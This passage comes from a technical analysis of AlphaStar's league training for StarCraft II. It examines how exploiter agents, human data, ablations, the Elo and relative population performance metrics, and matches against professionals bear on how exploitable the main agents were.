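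Each repetition tests the main agent against the strategies that an exploiter can reach within 4 billion steps from the supervised agent. If new exploiters repeatedly failed, that would be good evidence that few flaws remain for such strategies to exploit, but much weaker evidence about flaws that can be found only by a longer search or one that starts far from human play.

### Why an exploiter can be fragile

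The cannon rusher would be a poor choice for the ladder because it loses to anyone who is ready for it. This is acceptable in the league because the rusher only has to reveal a weakness in the main agents, and DeepMind never intended it to play against people.

Good exploiters are likely to be fragile, because in game theory a best response to a fixed strategy can ignore every other opponent. For instance, the best response to a player who favours rock is always to throw paper, which loses every time to scissors. An exploiter that also guarded against scissors would win less often against its target and reveal the flaw less clearly.

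Fragile specialists also take less training. A cannon rusher needs only a short sequence of skills and, unlike a robust agent, doesn't have to learn to manage a large late-game army. If every exploiter had to be robust, it would spend most of its training learning skills the main agents already had. Vinyals and colleagues argue that resetting exploiters encourages diversity and lets them discover specialist strategies quickly.

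Training against narrow exploiters can also weaken the main agent. Defending against a rush may mean building soldiers or defensive towers that are useless in most games. A main agent that met too many rushers could learn a cautious opening that loses to opponents who put everything into their economy. In the rock-paper-scissors example with 99 rock players, focusing on one scissors player made the agent worse against paper, which the league didn't contain.

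The main agent also plays against itself and older main agents, and it would lose some of those games if it opened cautiously, so it benefits from learning only as much caution as the rusher requires. Scouting is particularly valuable because it lets an agent build a defence only when the opponent is rushing. The balance still depends on the league containing opponents that punish too much caution.

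### How human data limits the search

Each reset returns an exploiter to the starting network, which was trained on human play. That network therefore matters more for exploiters than for main agents, which are never reset. DeepMind also used human data to define a penalty that applies throughout reinforcement learning and rewards for following particular human strategies.

The supervised agents learned from 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, rated above 3,500 MMR. DeepMind trained one network per race, then trained each further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. For Protoss, this second stage raised the win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. These agents could build every unit and varied their strategies from game to game. Vinyals and colleagues state that the main goal was a diverse policy, and the exploiters benefit directly from this diversity.

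*AlphaStar: Considerations and Human-like Constraints for Deep Learning Game Interfaces* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of AlphaStar's developers, gives another example of a plan that, like the switch to aircraft described earlier, works only if the player completes every step. To raid an opponent with Banshees, which are Terran aircraft, a player must scout, construct the right buildings, produce a Banshee, research invisibility for it and then control it well.

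If an agent without human data had to get five such parts right by chance, with a 1% probability for each, it would succeed once in ten billion attempts. An agent that has learned from people may already carry out the plan, though badly, in a few games out of a hundred, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve. An exploiter can therefore find a weakness quickly if it can exploit that weakness by improving or recombining what human players do.

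The second use of human data is a penalty whenever an agent's action probabilities differ from those of the supervised agent. The size of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one of its two directions is

$$\sum_{a} \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(a)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the learning agent takes action $a$ and $\pi_{\text{sup}}(a)$ is the supervised agent's probability for it. Suppose an agent has two options and now takes the first 90% of the time. If the supervised agent took it 30% of the time, the divergence is 0.79. If the supervised agent took it 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.8. Vinyals and colleagues do not specify the direction in their description, but the other one gives the same pattern, with values of 1.0 and 2.2.

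The penalty is therefore largest for choices that people almost never make. An exploiter can still learn a strange strategy if it wins enough games to outweigh the penalty, but the penalty applies from the first attempt, when the strategy still loses. The penalty is much smaller for a cannon rush, which many people play.

The third use of human data is the strategy statistic $z$, which comes from a human replay. It contains the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. In training, AlphaStar's main agents received a randomly sampled $z$ and a reward for following it. For the build order, the reward depends on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the human player built a pylon, a forge, a cannon and a gateway, and the agent built all of these in the same order except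 the cannon, the edit distance is 1. For the other items, the reward depends on the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists differ. Each type of reward was active with a probability of 25%.

These rewards force a main agent to practise strategies that it might otherwise abandon, including some that are hard to play well, which works against the narrowing that self-play tends to cause. The agent therefore isn't simply maximising its wins during training. DeepMind removed the instruction when it tested the agents, leaving them free to choose their own strategy.

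It isn't entirely clear whether exploiters received the same rewards as main agents. Vinyals and colleagues mention these rewards only for main agents in the Methods section, but they also write that the three kinds of agent differ only in their opponents and in how they are saved and reset. Having to follow a random strategy would often hinder a main exploiter, which needs to settle on whichever plan beats the main agents.

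Vinyals and colleagues used human data partly to make AlphaStar robust against "likely human play", which is a narrower aim than low exploitability. Choi adds that strategies agents develop without interacting with people may be irrelevant against people. It makes sense to focus the exploiters' limited training on human-like attacks for an agent that will play people on a ladder. But every exploiter in the league started from the supervised agent and was penalized for deviating from it, which leaves open whether an opponent that could search without these limits would find a strategy that beats AlphaStar.

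### The size of the league

Each of the 12 learning agents had its own copy of the training system. In each copy, 16 TPUs chose the agents' actions during 16,000 simultaneous matches, and another 16 TPUs updated the network, which had 139 million parameters. The matches ran on the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each.

The league used 384 TPUs for 44 days, or about 16,900 TPU-days, whereas the January 2019 league trained each agent on 16 TPUs for 14 days. The later league's nine exploiters used three quarters of its total, or about 12,700 TPU-days, so most of the computation trained agents that never played on the ladder. DeepMind could have used that computation to train the main agents longer or at a larger scale, so the exploiters were worthwhile only if they improved the main agents more than this extra training would have.

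By the end, the league contained almost 900 players. At 50,000 steps per second, an agent would process about 190 billion steps in 44 days. Under the step limits, each main agent and league exploiter would be saved about 95 times, and each main exploiter about 47 times. That would give a league of roughly 1,000 players even if no exploiter met its 70% condition. Exploiters that met it would raise the number, because they join the league early.

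The actual total is a little lower, which suggests that exploiters usually ran to their limits and rarely reached 70%. This inference depends on the speed figure. Each learner used its data twice, and if the 50,000 steps per second count both uses, the limits account for only about 500 players. Roughly 400 would then be early saves, most of them by successful exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many exploiters met the condition, which would directly show how often they succeeded in finding flaws.

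## Controlled experiments: what each part of the league added

Exploiters used most of the league's computation, so DeepMind needed evidence that they improved the main agents. It ran ablations, training smaller versions of the league with parts removed and comparing the results. Vinyals and colleagues report ablations of the exploiters, the matchmaking rules and the human data.

### The reduced league and its test opponents

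Repeating the 44-day run for every comparison would have taken a great deal of compute, so DeepMind ran the ablations on one map, Kairos Junction, with one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and stopped them after $10^{10}$ agent steps. Unless a test required otherwise, the league contained only main agents, which played half of their games in self-play and half against past players chosen by PFSP.

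A learner that processes 50,000 steps per second reaches $10^{10}$ steps in a little over two days. Under the full league's saving rules, a main agent would add only five players to the league in that time, and a main exploiter would finish only two training cycles. Problems that build up slowly, such as forgetting, may hardly appear in runs this short.

DeepMind rated the main agents from each run against 57 frozen Protoss agents:

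- 17 "validation agents", which DeepMind trained without exploiters, each to follow a hand-picked strategy such as a cannon rush or early flying units.
- The first 20 main agents that the full league saved.
- The first 20 league exploiters that the full league saved.

Each rating, called a test Elo, comes from 11,000 complete games. A bot that never acts sits at zero on the scale. StarCraft II's built-in Very Easy bot scores 418, its Elite bot 603 and the supervised agent 936. The model behind the ratings turns a gap between two agents into a win probability:

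$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)/400}}.$$

For a gap of 400 points, the formula with base $e$ gives a win rate of 73%. Vinyals and colleagues also give an approximation based on the normal distribution, which yields 84%, and the usual chess formula, with 10 in place of $e$, would yield 91%. The ratings are therefore safer for ranking agents than for calculating exact win rates.

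### Exploiters and the main agent's rating

The central comparison starts with main agents alone, adds main exploiters, and then adds league exploiters as well.

| League | Main agents' test Elo | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Plus main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The ratings are for the main agents, so they measure how much training against the exploiters improved them. Main exploiters added 153 points and league exploiters another 131. Under the paper's two formulas, the combined 284-point advantage corresponds to winning 67% or 76% of games.

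The paper reports no league with league exploiters but without main exploiters, so 131 points is the gain from adding league exploiters when main exploiters are already present. If both kinds find many of the same flaws, league exploiters alone might have produced most of the combined 284-point gain.

The comparison also may not have held computation constant, because the paper does not specify whether the limit of $10^{10}$ steps applied to each agent or to the whole league. If it applied to each agent, and the largest league had the usual one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters per race, that league used four times the computation of the main agent alone. The lone main agent had already gained 604 points over the supervised agent, and training it four times as long might have added some or all of the other 284. If the whole league shared the limit, the main agent in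 the largest league trained for perhaps a quarter as many steps and still scored much higher, which would be much stronger evidence for exploiters.

It is therefore unclear whether exploiters were worth their share of the full league's TPUs. A fair test would give a league without exploiters the same total computation, but the paper reports no such run.

### Seeds and noise

Vinyals and colleagues give one number for each setting, without error bars or a count of training runs. Their statement on replication covers the online games against people, but not the ablations. With 11,000 games per rating, chance in individual game results accounts for fewer than ten Elo points. Chance in training is a larger worry, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can settle on different strategies.

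The figure 1,540 appears in four comparisons: league composition, matchmaking, human data and limits on the agent's speed. It presumably comes from the same run each time. If that run was unlucky, all four comparisons would overstate the benefit of any setting that beat it.

The speed comparison gives an indirect idea of the noise. AlphaStar has a limit on how many actions per minute it may take, and DeepMind trained agents with the limit raised or lowered:

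| Share of AlphaStar's action limit | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

The ratings rise smoothly, level off and then fall slightly. Random swings of 150 points between runs would probably have made this curve more jagged, so the 284-point gain from both kinds of exploiter is unlikely to be luck. The 131-point gain from league exploiters alone is less certain. The fall at the end also surprised DeepMind, which suggested that faster agents refine their control of units instead of learning diverse strategies.

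### How the choice of test opponents affects the Elo

Twenty of the 57 test opponents are early league exploiters. A main agent that trained with league exploiters has practised against opponents that, like these, started from a supervised agent and used the same learning method. The test therefore favours the largest league.

Suppose two main agents win 40% and 70% of their games against the 20 league exploiters in the test, and both win 60% against the other 37 opponents. Their averages over all 57 are 53% and 64%, a gap of about 174 points under the rating formula. If the test included only two league exploiters, the gap would be about 26 points.

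The gain from main exploiters is harder to explain in this way because the test set contains none, so some of what the main agents learned from them must have carried over to other opponents. But main exploiters, league exploiters and the test agents all descend from supervised agents that copied human play, so their strategies can overlap. For example, a main exploiter that rediscovers the cannon rush prepares the main agent for the validation agent that uses it. The result is good evidence that exploiters helped the main agents against a range of human-like strategies, including some that the exploiters did not supply.

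None of the test opponents trained to beat the ablation agents, so test Elo measures the agents' average strength rather than how exploitable they are. DeepMind therefore added a second measure.

### Relative population performance

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced relative population performance (RPP) to compare two groups of agents when ratings are unreliable. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's strength is only meaningful relative to a particular set of opponents, so RPP compares whole leagues, assuming that each chooses the best possible mixture of its players.

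Let $P_{AB}$ be the table of win rates for each player in league $A$ against each player in league $B$. The two leagues play a game in which each picks a player at random from a mixture. At the Nash equilibrium of that game, league $A$ uses the mixture $p$ and league $B$ uses the mixture $q$. Then

$$\text{RPP}(A, B) = p^{\top} P_{AB}\, q,$$

which is $A$'s expected win rate. Two equally strong leagues score 50%. The following table gives the win rates for a league $A$ with two players against a league $B$ with two players.

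| | Against $B_1$ | Against $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 90% | 30% |
| $A_2$ | 20% | 60% |

If $A$ always sent $A_1$, $B$ would always send $B_2$ and hold $A$ to a 30% win rate. If $A$ always sent $A_2$, $B$ would always send $B_1$ and hold $A$ to 20%. The best plan for $A$ is to send $A_1$ 40% of the time and $A_2$ 60% of the time. It then wins 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48% against $B_1$ and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48% against $B_2$, so its win rate is the same whichever agent $B$ sends. $B$ can hold $A$ to 48% by sending $B_1$ 30% of the time and $B_2$ 70% of the time, so the RPP is 48%.

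The definition in *NeuPL* (2022), a paper on training populations of strategies, implies that a league with an RPP of $v$ against another league has some mixture with a win rate of at least $v$ against every mixture from that league. The guarantee applies only to that opposing league. If $B$ gained a third player that beat both $A_1$ and $A_2$ in 90% of games, the RPP would fall to 10%, although $A$ had not changed.

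### What RPP measures in the ablations

Vinyals and colleagues describe relative population performance (RPP) as a measure of exploitability, and it rose from 6% to 62% as DeepMind added exploiters. However, RPP covers the whole league, including the exploiters, while DeepMind sent a single main agent per race to the ladder.

In the example, $A_1$ could be a main agent and $A_2$ a fragile exploiter with a poor average record. With $A_1$ alone, the RPP is 30%. Adding $A_2$ raises it to 48% even if $A_1$ learns nothing, because the league can now switch between them. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every mixture available to one league is also available to another, the first can never do better than the second against any opponent. Adding players to a league can therefore never lower its RPP. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% probably came from the exploiters' contribution to the mixture,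 and the AlphaStar paper does not separate this from improvement in the main agents.

A low RPP still sets a lower bound on each agent's exploitability. If a league scores 6%, the opposing league has a mixture of agents against which no member of the first league, including the newest main agent, wins more than 6% of games. With wins worth 1 and losses worth −1, each member's exploitability is therefore at least 0.88. By the same reasoning, exploitability is at least 0.30 for every agent in the league with main exploiters, which scored 35%.

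A high RPP gives no such information. An RPP of 62% means that some mixture of the players does well against every opponent in the other league, but each player in the mixture could still have an opponent that beats it every time, as in rock-paper-scissors. The experiment shows that main agents trained without exploiters were very exploitable, but not how exploitable the others were.

The paper also doesn't name the opposing league for each score. The 62% league's opponent cannot have included all of that league's own players, because it could then have played the same mixture of them and won at least half the games. If the opponents were the other leagues in the comparison, the 6% league played against leagues that had exploiters and possibly more computation, which would partly explain its low score.

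Relative population performance (RPP) compares two leagues whose players may never have trained against each other. The exploiters in each league learned to beat their own league's main agents, and the other league's agents may have different flaws. RPP tests whether those exploits transfer, so it can easily miss a weakness that an opponent trained specifically to beat those agents would find.

### Matchmaking

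DeepMind ran a similar comparison of how a main agent chooses its opponents. Besides test Elo, it used a proxy for forgetting, which was the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions at each point in training, averaged over time.

| Opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) | 1,273 | 70% |
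| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play learns much faster than FSP. The agent trained by FSP ended only 207 points above the supervised agent, presumably because it spent most of its games on old copies it already beat. FSP's guarantee applies to the long run, whereas an experiment of $10^{10}$ steps favors fast learning, so FSP might have looked better in a longer one.

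The self-play agent learned quickly but forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. Averaged over training, the earlier version that did best against it won about 54% of their games. This is much milder forgetting than in the rock-paper-scissors example, where the lowest win rate is zero. The penalty for leaving human play and the rewards for following human strategies probably helped to keep older skills alive. The average can also hide bad periods, since a lowest win rate of 70% for two thirds of training and near zero for the rest would produce roughly the same figure.

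Mixing in PFSP raised the agent's lowest win rate against its past versions from 46% to 71%, but raised its test Elo by only 21 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise in training. The test Elo barely reflected a weakness that was plain in games against past versions, so a good test Elo doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

PFSP alone scored 130 points higher than FSP but showed about as much forgetting. In a more detailed analysis in the paper's extended data, Vinyals and colleagues report that PFSP produces a stronger population than FSP by RPP, a less exploitable solution, and a final agent that does better against the corresponding league. They cite this analysis to support their argument that PFSP helps an agent learn from rare exploits.

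The analysis gives only limited support for that argument. PFSP did better than FSP, but by default these leagues contained only main agents and their past copies, with no exploiters. A direct test would compare FSP and PFSP in leagues with exploiters, and the paper reports no such comparison. It also reports no test of the 15% of games that main agents in the full league reserved for forgotten players and past main exploiters. The main calculations in favour of PFSP, such as an exploiter's share of games rising from 1% to 77%, are therefore still arguments about how the rule should work.

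### Human data and the exploiters' starting point

Human data made the largest difference in these ablations. DeepMind started with none and added one use of it at a time.

| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Supervised agent, before reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
| Plus the penalty for differing from the supervised agent | 1,400 |
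| Plus the strategy statistic $z$ | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent finished below the Very Easy bot. In the full league, a main exploiter trains for at most $4 \times 10^9$ steps between resets, less than half the training this agent received. If each reset returned an exploiter to random parameters, it would presumably still be playing very badly when the system saved it, and the main agents would learn nothing from playing against it. Exploiters can become useful in so few steps because they reset to the supervised agent instead.

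Starting from human play was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent without the penalty gained only 84 points, and adding the penalty gained another 380. One reason may be that an agent without the penalty soon loses the human skills it began with. Most of its long action sequences are rewarded only at the end of the game, and a few bad updates can break them before it learns anything better.

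The penalty narrows an exploiter's search, but the exploiter may also need it to become competent within its training budget. Without the penalty, exploiters might have searched more widely but found fewer useful strategies.

The ablation results explain why every exploiter began with human play, but they don't show how many weaknesses the exploiters missed as a result, because the ablation measured the all-round strength of main agents. An exploiter needs only one plan that works against three opponents, and it might find one with less help from human data. DeepMind could have tested this by removing or weakening only the exploiters' penalty for departing from human play, then recording how often they succeeded and what strategies they used, but the paper reports no such experiment.

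### Training a fresh opponent

A more direct way to measure exploitability is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Researchers have used such learned best responses, some with added search, to estimate worst-case performance in several two-player zero-sum games where exact calculation is infeasible. The new opponent's average payoff, like a successful main exploiter's, is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

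This differs from RPP because the opponent trains against the target itself, so an exploit doesn't have to exist already in some league. The researcher can keep training the opponent for as long as the budget allows.

DeepMind used almost the same procedure for another purpose. To compare learning methods without the complications of a changing league, it froze the first ten league exploiters that the Protoss agents produced in the full league and trained a new agent against an equal mixture of them. The agent's average win rate depended heavily on the method:

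| Learning method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace, a correction for learning from games that a slightly older network played | 49% |
| Plus TD(λ), which improves the estimate of who is winning | 73% |
| Plus UPGO, which favours stretches of play that went better than expected | 82% |
| The full method, but without the opponent's information during training | 22% |

With the full method, the new agent's average payoff is 0.64, ignoring draws, so the mixture of ten exploiters has an exploitability of at least 0.64. This is unsurprising because DeepMind never intended these agents to be robust. The main weakness of the test is that a new agent may fail because it learned poorly, even when its opponents are exploitable. In the same table, all four learners faced the same opponents, but two won fewer than half their games, so their results alone would not have shown that those opponents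 were exploitable.

DeepMind does not report running this test on a main agent, either in the ablations or at the end of the 44 days. No other group appears to have published such a test of AlphaStar. It would be difficult for outsiders to run because it needs a frozen agent to attack, and the materials accompanying the paper include replays, pseudocode and details of the network's architecture, but not the trained networks.

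The main exploiters were the closest equivalent inside the league to an opponent that attacks only a frozen Protoss agent, and Vinyals and colleagues report that the exploiters' performance declined as training went on. But such an opponent has an easier task than an exploiter that faces three changing main agents, and it could train for much longer. Better-directed exploiters might also find more weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that exploiters trained towards specific goals spot weaknesses much better than unconditioned ones.

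Training a fresh opponent for ten times a main exploiter's step limit would have taken about nine days on 32 TPUs, or roughly 300 TPU-days, under 2% of what the league used. Training one against each of the main agents rated 1,540 and 1,824 would have tested directly whether exploiters reduce exploitability. If the fresh opponents learned to beat both agents about equally often, the 284-point gap between the agents would reflect strength against familiar strategies. If they did much worse against the agent trained with exploiters, and still did when they started from a network other than the supervised agent, that would be good evidence that the agent had become harder to exploit in general.

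## Records of the 44-day training run

DeepMind published measurements of the full league, but no test in which a fresh opponent attacks a frozen main agent. Vinyals and colleagues ran one tournament between all the players that the league saved, and another between the main agents and 17 agents from outside the league. The analysis took about 130 million games. If those games were spread evenly over the roughly 400,000 possible pairs of players, each pair played about 320, enough to measure a win rate to within a few percentage points. Chance in individual games therefore matters little, and a bigger limitation is that all the opponents came from DeepMind's own training methods.

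### The payoff matrix and its cycles

Vinyals and colleagues published the Protoss-against-Protoss part of the payoff matrix as a coloured grid, grouped by kind of agent. The main agents' results are almost transitive, with newer copies consistently beating older copies and exploiters. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, by contrast, each new version loses to the version two before it.

The main agents had already trained against these older copies and exploiters, and PFSP gave them extra games against any that beat them. Their wins show that they remembered what they had learned, but not that they were hard to exploit. The most useful cells for judging exploitability are those where a newly saved main exploiter meets the main agents of the same day, before they have trained against it. The paper gives no numbers for these cells.

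Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Across all three races, they found about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and about 200 that included only main agents.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020), a DeepMind paper that reuses the league's payoff matrix, explains how to count such cycles. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if player $i$ beats player $j$ and 0 otherwise. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $A^3$ is the number of three-player cycles through player $i$. Adding up the diagonal counts each cycle three times. The method fails for longer cycles because it also counts routes that visit a player twice.

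The raw counts exaggerate the difference between exploiters and main agents, because the league had far more groups of three that included an exploiter. If about 250 of 900 players were main agents, the comparison looks like this:

| Groups of three players | Possible groups | Cycles | Share that are cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 2.6 million | about 200 | 1 in 13,000 |
| At least one exploiter | 118 million | about 3,000,000 | 1 in 40 |

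Cycles were therefore about 300 times as common in groups with an exploiter, not 15,000 times. The 70% threshold also excludes weaker cycles, such as one in which three main agents each beat the next in 60% of games.

The cycles are good evidence that the exploiters specialised. In one such cycle, a rush might beat an agent that invests heavily in its economy, that agent might beat a cautious defender, and the defender might beat the rush. Cycles can arise even if all three agents lose to every main agent, so the number of cycles doesn't show how often exploiters beat their targets.

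### The Nash distribution over time

For each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash distribution of the players saved so far. Most of the weight went to recent players. Player 40, for instance, had some weight from its creation on day 20 until day 25, when newer agents completely dominated it. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the league did not forget or cycle much.

Old players regained little weight in the Nash equilibrium of the AlphaStar league. If the league had been cycling, they would have regained weight, as rock does when scissors joins a league of rock and paper.

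However, a Nash distribution that favours recent players doesn't show that the newest one is safe on its own. Suppose a league has only three players:

- The newest main agent beats the previous main agent in 60% of games.
- The previous main agent beats an exploiter in 90% of games.
- The exploiter beats the newest main agent in 70% of games.

The Nash distribution gives 57% to the newest main agent, 29% to the previous one and 14% to the exploiter. Although main agents have 86% of the weight, the newest one loses most of its games against the exploiter. On the ladder, no older copy could make up for such a weakness. The published plot numbers only main agents, so it is unclear how much weight the exploiters received.

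### Whether strong players have fewer counters

Czarnecki and colleagues used the same matrix to study how cycles vary with strength. They computed the Nash distribution, put all the players with positive weight into a first cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. For example, suppose a game has five strategies: rock, paper, scissors, a master strategy that beats all the others, and one that always forfeits. The first cluster contains only the master strategy, the second contains rock, paper and scissors, and the third contains the strategy that forfeits.

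Czarnecki and colleagues argue that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, with few strategies at the highest and lowest skill levels and many that counter one another in between. The AlphaStar league had this shape too. If StarCraft II itself has it, exploiters should find fewer weaknesses as the main agents get stronger, because strong strategies have fewer counters.

They also prove that an agent that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a stronger cluster. This is a theoretical reason to use exploiters, which can supply the missing members of a cluster for the main agents to train against. But the theorem is about clusters of the whole game, and the league contains only the strategies its agents found.

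The matrix is weak evidence about the whole game. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that it describes the league that AlphaStar's training produced and not necessarily StarCraft II. The earliest players look as if they were trying to lose, because every later agent trained to beat them and they never trained to defend themselves. The training could also explain the narrow top. The strongest players are probably mostly late copies of the three main agents, so the top would look narrow even if there were strong counters that no agent had found.

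A separate proof shows that 900 players could cover only a small part of the game's cyclic structure. Suppose two StarCraft agents can see each other and make 60 harmless movements per second. In ten minutes, each could send 36,000 bits, enough to identify itself as one of $2^{36000}$ strategies. The agents could then win or lose according to any table agreed in advance, including one that puts all the strategies in a single cycle. Nobody would play this way, and most such strategies are weak, so the proof gives little information about the cycles that matter in competitive play.

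### Validation agents

The main agents never trained against the 17 validation agents, which DeepMind also used in the ablations, so these agents are a more independent test. Vinyals and colleagues counted a validation agent as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games against it, and they report that the share of beaten agents rose steadily during training.

The figure's caption almost certainly describes the wrong measure. It gives the share of validation agents that beat the main agents, but the axis label is "Validation strategies beaten", which matches the main text. The caption also treats the rise as a sign of robustness, which would make no sense if more validation agents were beating the main agents.

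The measure is coarse because a main agent that wins 82 of 160 games against a cannon rusher gets the same credit as one that wins all 160. An agent could therefore count as beating 100% of the validation agents and still lose nearly half its games to each. The paper doesn't report the individual win rates, which would show whether this happened.

The rising share of validation agents that the main agents beat is still reasonable evidence that the main agents improved against strategies they had not faced in exactly that form during training. But the validation agents used known strategies, and none trained to find weaknesses in the final main agents. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the main agents would perform against unfamiliar strategies or opponents that adapt.

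### Army compositions

Vinyals and colleagues also recorded which units the Protoss agents built during the run. They left out workers and divided the average number of each unit by the average for the most common unit. An agent that averaged 12 Stalkers, 6 Zealots and 3 Immortals would score 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

The main agents' armies changed over the 44 days, but the exploiters switched compositions much faster, which fits their purpose of trying strategies that the main agents neglected. Some of this variety probably came from resetting the exploiters to the supervised agent, whose play was already diverse, rather than from anything the exploiters discovered.

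Unit counts also leave out much of what makes a strategy dangerous. Photon cannons are buildings, so a cannon rush would barely appear in the record. An agent that builds only Stalkers in half its games and only Zealots in the other half can have the same average as one that always mixes them. The counts also leave out timing, although ten units that could win the game at minute three may be useless at minute eight.

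Variety among the exploiters did not necessarily make the main agents more varied. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent, who built their own StarCraft II league, counted the units in AlphaStar's games against people. Against other Zerg players, the Zerg agent seemed to rely on only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. The sample is small, as only 6 of the agent's 30 games in the final evaluation were against Zerg. A narrow army may also be the best choice in that match-up.

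### What the exploiters are known to have found

Vinyals and colleagues give almost no information about particular exploits. They write that exploiters "may rapidly discover specialist strategies", but they do not describe one. The strategies they name, cannon rushes and early flying units, are ones DeepMind trained the validation agents to use. Czarnecki and colleagues mention AlphaStar's exploiters as an example of reinforcement learning finding strategies that meet their training goal but are easy to exploit, but they don't describe the strategies either.

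The published replays are of AlphaStar's online games, which the exploiters didn't play. Outsiders therefore cannot trace how an exploiter found a flaw, how the main agents responded, or whether a later exploiter found a way around the defence. Records showing this would be the most direct evidence that exploiters worked as DeepMind intended.

### Why the main exploiters' ratings fell

Vinyals and colleagues rated every saved player on its games against the whole league, with the built-in Elite bot set at zero. The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races, while the main exploiters' ratings fell over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this fall, together with the better results against validation agents, as a sign that the main agents became more robust.

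Han and colleagues, by contrast, observe from the payoff matrix that the main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agent as training went on, and argue that DeepMind should have used the computation elsewhere. The three main exploiters used a quarter of the league's TPUs, or about 4,200 TPU-days.

The ratings alone don't show how well the exploiters did against their targets. A late exploiter that won 75% of its games against the current main agents but only 35% against everyone else would have done its job well. Its rating would still be lower than that of an exploiter that won half its games against everyone.

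The size of the league suggests that main exploiters rarely succeeded early, provided that the published speed of 50,000 steps per second did not count each step twice. The creation of player 40 on day 20 suggests that it did not. If the numbering counts the copies of one main agent, that date implies about 46,000 steps per second, while with double counting the 40th copy would have appeared around day 37. At two copies of each main agent per day, the league would have about 920 players if every exploiter ran to its step limit, which is close to the actual total. If main exploiters had typically succeeded halfway to the limit, they would have added about 130 more players. This calculation assumes that all agents trained at similar speeds, and it can't rule out successes shortly before the limit.

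Exploiters may have failed because the main agents had few flaws left, but the exploiters also had a growing disadvantage in training time. Each main exploiter trained for about a day at most before it reset, while the main agents had trained for about five times as long by day 5 and about 40 times as long by day 40. A late exploiter could find a real weakness and still lose because it controlled its units badly or could not keep up economically, so exploiters could become less successful even if the main agents' flaws remained.

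This handicap matters less for simple exploits such as rushes, so the exploiters' failures are better evidence that the main agents could defend against these than against plans that take weeks to learn.

Han and colleagues note that the league exploiters' ratings kept rising even though these agents reset about every two days on average. They infer that AlphaStar's exploiters could quickly become competitive with the main agents, which seems to conflict with their criticism of the main exploiters. However, the two kinds of exploiter had different opponents, and league exploiters often trained for longer. About a third of the league exploiters' saved copies came from agents that had already been saved at least four times without a reset. These long-lived agents may account for much of the rise.

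Han and colleagues' criticism of the cost may hold even if the main agents had become robust. The main agents learn little from an exploiter that almost always loses, because PFSP rarely selects it as an opponent. It could still be useful as a test, but only if it had trained enough to find the remaining flaws.

The published ratings fit both explanations, but further experiments could separate them:

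| Test | Result if the main agents were robust | Result if the exploiters were undertrained |
|---|---|---|
| Train an exploiter ten times as long against a frozen late main agent | It still loses most games | It learns to win |
| Start the exploiter from a strong older main agent instead of the supervised agent | It still loses most games | It wins within the usual step limit |
| Watch replays of exploiters' losses | The main agent scouts the attack and responds well | The attack surprises the main agent, but the exploiter carries it out badly |

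The second test changes more than the exploiter's skill, because an older main agent may share its target's blind spots. A failure would therefore be less informative than a success.

In Han and colleagues' league at Tencent, most exploiters continued from earlier exploiters instead of always returning to the supervised agent. These exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout 57 days of training. This suggests that resets can hold exploiters back. However, AlphaStar's league processed training data about 30 times as fast, so the Tencent main agent may have had more flaws to find.

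## Matches and ladder games against people

DeepMind trained every opponent in its internal tournaments with the same methods as AlphaStar. People are a more independent test because they can use plans that no agent in the league ever tried. But a person is more likely to find an exploit after several games against the same opponent, and in most of DeepMind's contests people had no chance to play that many.

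### The December 2018 matches

AlphaStar first played professionals in private. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. On 19 December, after another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Korzekwa (2019) gives these dates in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, and notes that DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019.

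All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst, the only matchup and map the agents had trained for. MaNa is a Protoss player, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest. TLO normally plays Zerg. According to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), TLO prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and rated his play with that race below professional standard. The match against MaNa is therefore better evidence of the agents' strength, but five games is a small sample. Agents that won only 55% of their games against him would still win all five about 5% of the time.

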